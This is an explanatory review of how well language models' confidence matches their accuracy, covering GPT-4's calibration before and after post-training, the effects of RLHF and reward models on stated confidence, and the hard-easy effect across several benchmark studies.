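LLM judges can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that they may introduce their own biases. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge for two of their datasets and GPT-4 for TriviaQA, where GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) checked 100 verdicts from another judge by hand and disagreed with fewer than 6%. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that the same judge can reach different verdicts when its prompt changes.

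GPT-4's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.024 with one stated guess and 0.041 with four. A judge that is wrong a few percent of the time could produce a difference of that size if most of its mistakes go in the same direction. The much larger differences on TruthfulQA are harder to explain this way.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If the existing signals are unreliable, developers can train a model to produce a better one. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 by training models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a test of predicting the missing word in a passage. Adding that task to the training raised the second score to 0.85.

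Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn from such training. Using multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, they trained ten open models to estimate the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated estimates barely correlated with this probability (0.04). After training, an added output computed from the model's internal state had a correlation of 0.73 with it on topics left out of the training.

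They then compared the trained confidence with *output consistency*, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here M is the number of options and p_i is the probability of option i. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain to choose the same option every time. In the Canberra example, where the normalised probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, consistency is about 0.38. A model that gave Sydney a probability of 0.99 would have a consistency of about 0.95, even though it would almost always be wrong.

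On medical topics left out of the training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model was far too confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions, as the arithmetic problems were all much alike. After training on arithmetic, the models' confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic problems but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training data. The models also learned to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy.

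One explanation is that a model can learn its success rate on familiar kinds of question, but on other kinds its confidence depends only on how strongly it favours an answer. If its training text contained a common mistake, it may favour a false answer as strongly as a true one. A low ECE after such training may therefore not carry over to new subjects, and the model's consistent errors would be the most likely to go unnoticed. The study covered only small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger models, or models that check their work, may behave differently.

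## GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the same multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. Later papers often cite this result as evidence that turning a base model into an assistant damages its calibration.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI took the questions from a subset of MMLU and recorded the token probabilities of all four answer options for each one. The technical report shows a reliability diagram of these probabilities for each version of the model, with the ECE printed inside. OpenAI concludes in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

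OpenAI reports no statistical test or confidence interval, so "significantly" does not refer to a test result. It also omits the number of questions, how it selected them, the prompt, the ECE formula and each version's accuracy on the subset.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-4's ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. Suppose the MMLU subset had 1,000 four-option questions, and therefore 4,000 option probabilities, of which 2,750 were near 0.01, 720 were near 0.98, and the other 530 were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.008 from chance alone, so 0.007 would be as low as could be expected. With 100 questions, the average would be about 0.024, which suggests that OpenAI used at least several hundred. An ECE of 0.074 would be far outside the range of chance with either number of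 questions.

### The effect of counting every option

The plots include every option, so the printed values appear to be per-option ECEs, which can be much lower than top-answer ECEs. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, gets 86 right, and always gives its chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. Its top-answer ECE is 0.14, while its per-option ECE is 0.07.

| Options | Number | Probability | Correct | Gap | Share of probabilities | Contribution to ECE |
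|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 100 | 1 | 86 | 0.140 | 0.25 | 0.035 |
| Not chosen | 300 | 0 | 14 | 0.047 | 0.75 | 0.035 |

The per-option ECE is 0.07. The top-answer ECE, which uses only the first row, is 0.14. The accuracy in the example is close to the 86.4% that the GPT-4 base model scored on MMLU, but this does not show that the post-trained GPT-4 was always certain, because many other patterns of confidence would also give an ECE near 0.07.

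The same arithmetic does put a rough limit on GPT-4's overconfidence. Whenever a chosen answer is wrong, one of the other options is right, so if the chosen answers are right 10 times fewer than their probabilities imply, the other options must be right 10 times more than theirs imply. Per-option ECE includes both differences but averages over four probabilities per question instead of one. It is therefore at least half the model's overall overconfidence, as long as chosen and unchosen options fall in different bins. They can share a bin only at probabilities of about 0.5 or less, so the limit should be nearly right for a model that is usually confident. Overconfidence in the chosen answers would then be at most about 0.014 for the base model and 0.15 for the post-trained one.

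### Accuracy barely changed

OpenAI also gave both versions the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the LSAT, several Advanced Placement tests and three sommelier exams. The average score was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after post-training. Scores rose on some exams, such as the AMC 12, a school mathematics competition (20% to 32%), and fell on others, such as AP Calculus BC (66.7% to 57.8%).

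The averages on these exams make it unlikely that a large loss of knowledge caused the higher ECE. More likely, the probabilities changed while the answers stayed about as good. The exams differ from MMLU, however, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing each exam answer, which it did not do in the calibration test if OpenAI read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the post-trained model did much better.

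The calibration test did not include people, so it cannot show whether either version of GPT-4 is better calibrated than a person. It also covers only token probabilities, not the confidence a model states in words. In tests by Tian and colleagues, the post-trained GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than the agreement among its sampled answers.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

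During pre-training, a model sees real text and at each position receives a penalty of −log p, called the log loss, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the model minimises its expected loss by giving each token its true probability.

Suppose that on many two-option questions a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.70, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Using natural logarithms, its average loss is:

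−0.6 · log 0.7 − 0.4 · log 0.3 = 0.696

With a probability of 0.60, the loss would be 0.673. The model could make this improvement without learning any new facts, by assigning 0.60 whenever it would have assigned 0.70. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training on a huge amount of text should already have made such easy improvements.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that a model can become well calibrated before it becomes accurate. They studied Pythia, a family of open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight sizes had an ECE below 0.1 when predicting the next token of ordinary text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's ECE settled at a low level early in training, while its accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, all the Pythia models scored only slightly better than guessing, but the larger ones had a lower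 ECE because they gave lower confidences.

The argument depends on when training stops. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models stop training before the loss on unseen text rises. Developers of image classifiers care about the share of correct labels and often continue after the loss starts to rise. This may explain why some of the image networks that Guo and colleagues tested were so overconfident.

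### From option letters to the meaning of an answer

On a multiple-choice question, the next token is the whole answer, so calibrated token probabilities make the answer probabilities calibrated too. When the question is open, the model divides its probability among several wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The log loss applies to tokens, so it is not obvious that the total probability of all the ways to say Paris should also be calibrated.

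Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of when it will be. Let c be the total probability of the model's most likely answer in all its wordings. Consider a simple change to the model that depends only on c:

new probability of a text ∝ old probability × exp(τ(c)), if the text gives the most likely answer

Other texts keep their old weights, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. The function τ can be any adjustment between −1 and 1. If c is 0.70 but such answers are right only 60% of the time, multiplying the weight of the most likely answer by 0.643 reduces its probability to 0.60. The explanation then has three steps:

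1. A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no change of this kind lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
2. A base model has already made any such change that is easy to learn. This is an assumption, for which earlier work gives partial theoretical support.
3. The change is easy to learn if the model can predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer. It has to adjust the probabilities from its first token onwards, before it has settled on a wording. For this step the researchers prove a weaker result, that a small addition to the model could make the change if these predictions were available.

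The model only needs to predict which answers it will give, not which answer is right. The explanation also covers only questions similar to the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen because people get them wrong.

The researchers tested the explanation in more than 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, in most cases with the help of another language model. They used agreement among the responses as the measure of confidence, graded only the most common answer, and measured calibration with smooth ECE.

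Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More capable base models were not better calibrated, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that they were on multiple-choice questions.

Base models became underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned step by step. On the easier problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up much less than 100% of the responses. This agrees with the explanation, because a model that needs to reason cannot predict its final answer at the start. To test this directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, the answers that base models of five sizes would give. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

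### The loss in newer models

Calibration has also worsened after post-training in models other than GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. They measured calibration from the token probabilities of the option letters, using ten bins. They tested each post-trained model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with the *chat template*, the format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. This separated the effect of training from the effect of the template.

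| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training raised the mean ECE by 0.131, and the chat template added another 0.027. Average accuracy also rose, from 68% for the base models to 73% for the post-trained models with the template. The increase in ECE varied greatly between models; it roughly doubled for Llama 3.1 70B, while Gemma 3 4B's ECE became almost seven times as large.

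These values are probably not on the same scale as OpenAI's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they used the probabilities of all four options, but the results look like top-answer ECEs. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time with the template. A completely certain model with that accuracy would have a per-option ECE of 0.21 and a top-answer ECE of 0.42, and the reported value is 0.421. The table therefore doesn't show that post-training harmed these models' calibration three times as much as GPT-4's.

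The damage to calibration from post-training may also show up as sensitivity to how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base Llama 2 model with the chat version, which Meta trained with RLHF. The base model was already well calibrated on single wordings of a question, and combining its answers to several wordings improved calibration only slightly. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording.

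### Instruction tuning or RLHF

Post-training usually includes at least *instruction tuning* and RLHF. In instruction tuning, the language model learns to predict example responses to instructions, with the same log loss as in pretraining. RLHF usually uses a separate *reward model*, which learns people's preferences and scores the language model's responses during training.

In theory, RLHF is the more obvious suspect because maximising a reward does not favour calibrated probabilities. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports B with a probability of 0.7 and C with 0.3, and the model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers B with probability q, its expected reward is:

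0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, where the model always answers B, whereas the log loss is lowest at q = 0.7. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which weakens this pull towards certainty but does not remove it.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the pattern this reasoning predicts in three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. The base version and a version with only instruction tuning were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, was much worse calibrated.

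Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite result with LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They tuned it on instructions from either Alpaca, which a GPT model had generated, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written. They measured ECE on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, and the increase grew with each of the three passes over the data. Alpaca raised ECE more than the same amount of OpenAssistant data did. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because Alpaca's responses are less varied.

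Calibration suffered less with LoRA, a tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. Further passes with LoRA often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. On MMLU, one pass over OpenAssistant, or over Alpaca with LoRA, left the model better calibrated than it was before tuning.

When Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model they had tuned on Alpaca, its ECE did not rise significantly. This is weak evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration, because they used LoRA for this stage, and their results show that LoRA limits the harm. The model was also already poorly calibrated when RLHF began, and the preference rankings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

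The conflict over instruction tuning may be smaller than it looks. Training on log loss encourages calibration only on text similar to the training data, and only until the model starts to overfit. Several passes over a small, repetitive set of instructions could easily violate both conditions, which would explain why calibration worsened with each pass and worsened less with more varied data. The studies also measured confidence differently. Zhu and colleagues used the probability of a single token, while Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement in meaning among 50 sampled responses.

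Both studies applied preference training only after instruction tuning, and each followed a single model through the stages. OpenAI published calibration results only for the base model and the finished GPT-4, so its figures cannot show which part of post-training made calibration worse.

### Reward models that favour confident answers

RLHF could also cause overconfidence if reward models give higher rewards to responses that sound certain. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which one is labelled as better. They added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each response. When they compared two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3, the reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, for both the better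 and the worse responses.

The assistants showed a similar change on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Models with only instruction tuning spread their stated confidence over more of the scale, while versions trained further with RLHF or DPO mostly gave scores near the top.

Higher confidence did not always come with a higher ECE, though. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, and tested it on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In their table, ECE was lower than before RLHF in 9 of the 12 comparisons, although they write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose in some comparisons and fell in others, mostly by less than 0.02.

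The lower ECEs came largely from better answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama3-8B's accuracy with reasoning rose from 55% before PPO to 74% after it, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence can be at most the sum of accuracy and ECE, which was 0.985 before PPO and 0.996 after it. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equalled that sum both times, and so stayed close to 1 while accuracy rose.

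Results from a different version of the training fit the explanation better. In this version, 25% of the single-question prompts used in PPO included a request for a confidence score, so the reward model could reward high scores directly. Llama3-8B then had a higher ECE than before RLHF in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On TruthfulQA without reasoning, ordinary PPO reduced the ECE from 0.46 to 0.43, while PPO with confidence requests raised it to 0.55. The sum of accuracy and ECE was 0.87 before RLHF, 0.89 after ordinary PPO and 0.99 after PPO with confidence requests.

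Leng and colleagues then corrected the reward model by training it to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. With the corrected reward model, Llama3-8B had a lower ECE on all six question sets than with the original, given the same confidence requests and no step-by-step reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, for example, its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.12. This is good evidence that the reward model's preference can cause overconfidence. But the correction mostly lowered the model's stated confidence without making it more informative. AUROC in those six tests was between 0.49 and 0.61, so stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right.

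Leng and colleagues studied the confidence a model states in writing, while OpenAI measured token probabilities. Reward models' preference for the words "Confidence: 9" does not by itself explain why a language model would assign too high a probability to the letter B. A preference for firm answers over hesitant ones could help explain it, but Leng and colleagues did not test for one.

### Answers presented as the model's own

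Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that assistants are overconfident partly because they judge answers that appear to be their own. In their main experiment, they gave each model an MMLU question with one of the four options as the answer. In one version the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. They measured the model's confidence with P(True), a stated percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and repeated this for every option. The table shows how much higher the model's confidence was when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn.

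| Models | Measure | P(True) | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, mean | Confidence | +0.158 | +0.181 | +0.268 |
| Six open models, mean | ECE | +0.098 | +0.179 | +0.261 |
| GPT-5.2 | Confidence | +0.076 | +0.112 | +0.222 |
| GPT-5.2 | ECE | +0.077 | +0.087 | +0.113 |

The effect varied in strength. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE rose by only 0.020 for percentages and 0.025 for phrases, increases that could be due to chance. For Qwen3 4B, the difference in ECE with P(True) was 0.002.

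The models were overconfident in both versions. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. The average total was about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, and about 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

In the multiple-choice experiment, the models had not chosen the answers attributed to them, and three-quarters of those answers were wrong. The experiment therefore tests the effect of presenting an answer as the model's own, not the effect of the model having produced it. The wording of the prompts also differed. When asking for confidence as a percentage, the researchers referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so part of the effect may come from that word. ECE also rose in further tests on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU without listed options, by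 averages of 0.06 to 0.18.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting a model's answer in a user message before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This takes little effort and usually reduces overconfidence, but their plots show no clear separation between the model's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, so it may not help users much in deciding which answers to check.

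This bias cannot explain most of the difference between base and post-trained models. With all three methods, all six post-trained models had a higher ECE than their base versions even without the chat template. Adding the template made the calibration of P(True) worse for three models and better for the other three. The bias also does not apply directly to OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 if OpenAI read the letter probabilities before the model had given an answer. The chat template might still have contributed to post-trained GPT-4's ECE of 0.074, as it did to the ECE of the six open models' token probabilities, but OpenAI does not state which format it used.

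## How question difficulty shapes the error reported for a model

OpenAI tested both versions of GPT-4 on the same questions, but a single model's ECE can change tenfold when the questions change. Michael and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.05 for GPT-4o on science questions and 0.50 on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. GPT-4o's mean confidence was similar on both, at 92% and 86%, but it got 97% of the science questions right and only 36% of the puzzles.

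### High confidence on every question

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. A model whose confidence is about 95% on every question therefore has an ECE of about 0.05 on a test where it gets 90% right, and about 0.45 on one where it gets 50% right.

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,500 questions from each of four tests and asked it for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

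| Test | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 92.0% | 99.9% | 0.08 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 89.4% | 98.4% | 0.10 |
| MMLU | 82.1% | 99.9% | 0.17 |
| TriviaQA | 60.3% | 99.9% | 0.40 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean confidence was the same on science and trivia questions, so its lower ECE on science does not by itself show that it was better at assessing its answers there.

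The full study covered four models and 24,000 trials:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 points | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 points | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 points | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 points | 0.726 |

Ghosh and Panday compare these results to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill in a field tend to overestimate their ability. But three of the four models had a mean confidence between 95% and 100%, so the less accurate ones were bound to have a higher ECE. Claude Haiku 4.5, the exception, was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but better calibrated, because its confidence was lower. Its lead did not hold on TriviaQA, where its ECE was 0.43, slightly higher than that of either Gemini model.

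Some of the data look wrong. Kimi K2 got 6.6% on HellaSwag, where each question has four options and guessing would score about 25%, so the software probably misread many of its answers. Two of the reported standard deviations for confidence are impossible. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidences with a mean of m have a standard deviation of at most √(m(100 − m)). That limit is 35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the paper reports 41 and 16. Kimi K2's ECE of 0.726 may therefore reflect faulty data as much as overconfidence.

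### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues provide better evidence. They registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. They report a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points. Weighting their detailed results by the number of questions in each set gives about 81% and 72%, but the difference is the same.

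The average hides large differences between the sets. These are the means across the 11 models:

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
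| HaluEval (rating a supplied answer) | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles. This is the hard-easy effect, which psychologists had long observed in people. HaluEval fits this pattern less well. The researchers supplied its answers and deliberately made about half of them false, so accuracy on HaluEval does not measure difficulty.

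Difficulty also depends on the model. Seven of the models solved between 29% and 45% of the logic puzzles, with ECEs from 0.32 to 0.57. The other four solved more than 95%, with ECEs from 0.01 to 0.15. The researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 puzzles. Small differences between models on this set could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the two groups, from 0.15 to 0.32, is harder to explain that way.

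A model can have a higher ECE on an easier test. If its confidence is always 80%, its ECE is lowest when it gets 80% of the questions right and rises as its accuracy moves above or below that. OpenAI's o3 had its three highest ECEs on the three sets where it was most accurate. On the reading questions, it was right 98% of the time with a mean confidence of 76%, and its ECE was 0.22.

### LifeEval: changing only the difficulty

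The other sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and an age they reached, and gives its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Guessing within 20 years is easy when the person is a man who has already reached 80, but guessing within one year is hard when the question gives only the person's sex.

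US life tables give the actual probability that a guess of k is within r years:

P(within r years of k) = Σ S_i · q_i, for i = k − r to k + r

Here S_i is the probability that the person survives to age i, given their sex and current age, and q_i is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The researchers define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the probability of the most likely guess.

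A model that always made the best guess would have scored 56.8% on average. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55%, and the smallest scored 48%. Since their guesses were almost equally good, the large differences in ECE came mainly from differences in their confidence. The five models that developers market as reasoning models, including o3 (0.029), had a mean ECE of 0.037. The six ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o (0.085), had a mean of 0.150.

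The hard-easy effect appeared here too. On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models were overconfident, with a mean confidence of 34.2% and a true probability of 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with a mean confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%.

To compare models, the researchers calculated the slope at which overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, while a slope of 1 means confidence hardly responds to difficulty. The mean slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. GPT-4o's was 0.60, and Claude Haiku 3's was 0.996.

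Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables, which are public. Another language model, acting as a judge, found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% of o3's and none of GPT-4o's. But memorization can't explain the whole advantage. Claude Sonnet 3.7, also a reasoning model, had an ECE of only 0.040, though the judge found such evidence in just one of its 751 answers.

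### Regression to the mean

According to Michael and colleagues, the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder or easier.

A model that is perfectly calibrated overall can still be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because the two errors can cancel. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, all with a confidence of 0.70, and gets 90 of the easy ones and 50 of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is also 0.70, so its ECE is zero, but a researcher who tested it only on the hard questions would report an ECE of 0.20 and call the model overconfident.

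The same reasoning applies when confidence varies. Let q be the model's actual chance of getting a question right and c its confidence. If the model is calibrated, the average q among questions with confidence c is c itself, so the covariance of c and q equals the variance of c. The straight line that best predicts confidence from the actual chance of success then has this slope:

slope = Var(c) / Var(q)

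The slope can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if confidence reflects every difference in difficulty. Otherwise, confidence is on average too high on the hardest questions and too low on the easiest.

A high ECE on a hard test is weak evidence that something in a model's training inflated its confidence. Results on easier questions help to identify the cause. If the model is underconfident on those by a similar amount, it is probably just poor at recognising difficulty. If it is overconfident on them too, it probably has a general bias towards high confidence. Michael and colleagues attribute part, but not all, of the 9-point average to their choice of hard questions.

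Overconfidence harms a user who relies on an answer given at 90% just as much when regression to the mean causes it. In LifeEval, the prompt stated the margin, so the models had the information they needed to adjust their confidence. When the margin was narrow, the reasoning models lowered their confidence much more than the chat models did, so much of the chat models' error was avoidable.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

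Models are especially likely to be overconfident on questions chosen because models fail them. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-written questions, mostly with short answers. A question reached human review only if several leading models answered it wrongly or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists each model's accuracy and, for nearly all, a calibration error based on stated confidence. This error is a root mean square in percentage points, so it is not directly comparable with ECE. When the exam first appeared, models typically had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points.

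*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI models on this exam and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% | 93% | 83 |
| o1, GSM8K | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |
| o3, Humanity's Last Exam | 20.3% | 55% | 34 |
| o3, GSM8K | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |

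Whether o1 has a higher or lower expected calibration error than the other model depends on the test. Its confidence was high on both tests, which produced a small error on GSM8K and a large one on the exam.

o3's error on the exam was lower because its confidences were lower and more widely spread, but they did not indicate which answers were right. Han and colleagues kept o3's answers and replaced its confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100. The resulting error was 36, not significantly different from o3's own 34. The wording of the prompt also affected the error. On GSM8K, o3's error fell from 24 to 9 when the prompt also asked for an explanation of the confidence.

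Calibration errors on the exam are lower for recent models. On Scale Labs' table in late 2026, models with accuracy below 10% have errors from 69 to 89, while those above 40% have errors from 20 to 51. Much of this decline would happen even if the models' confidence stayed the same. For example, a model that gave 90% confidence to every answer would have an error of 85 at 5% accuracy and 45 at 45% accuracy.

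Comparing models with the same accuracy removes the effect of question difficulty. Two models near the top of the table score 46.5% and 46.4% but have calibration errors of 20 and 51, so the difference must come from their confidence. Mistakes in the answer key can also inflate these errors, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong and counts as overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

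### Recent models on other questions

Claude Opus 4.6 has a calibration error of 46 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it scores 34%. It looks far better calibrated in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on 200 multiple-choice questions written for the test and kept private. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% right, with an ECE of 0.069. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.067 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.086.

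Accuracy does not explain all the differences in ECE on this test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 got 55% and 58% of the questions right, but their ECEs were 0.344 and 0.169. Models can avoid overconfidence on hard questions when the difficulty is obvious, which is an exception to the hard-easy effect. A quarter of the questions ask for facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually gave their answers to these questions a confidence of 25%, which the prompt had defined as random guessing, and they were right more often than that.

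A medical study shows how question difficulty can complicate comparisons between subjects. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 exam questions in each of 20 medical specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
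| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Averaged over the models, ECE was lowest for skin (0.041), where accuracy was highest, and highest for social and preventive medicine (0.141), where accuracy was lowest. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so the models may have faced harder questions in preventive medicine. With 100 questions per specialty, some of the error is also due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 90% confidence would have an average ECE of about 0.024.

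Underconfidence raises ECE, just as overconfidence does. A model that gets every answer right with 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.10. An ECE of 0.10 therefore does not mean that at least one in ten recommendations is confidently wrong, although the study suggests it does.

Newer models can still be very overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had a mean confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%.

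The gap was much larger on unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. On the remaining 87, the model's mean forecast of success was 61.7%, but it resolved 9 (10.3%), for an ECE of 0.513.

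The selection of problems accounts for part of this. Every forecast was at least 0.50, so nine successes in 87 attempts would give an ECE of at least about 0.40. Listing only the problems that looked most promising also favours those whose chances the model had overestimated, which is another case of regression to the mean. The forecasts were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 0.75 or higher and 5 of the other 70.

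### What developers report

Most of these figures come from outside researchers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model reports and found results on dozens of capability and safety tests but none on calibration. The reports covered GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They describe OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as a notable exception that later releases did not follow.

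The review is meant as an illustration, not a complete survey, and may have missed isolated cases. It supports a claim about common practice in those nine families, but it can't show that no developer publishes calibration results.

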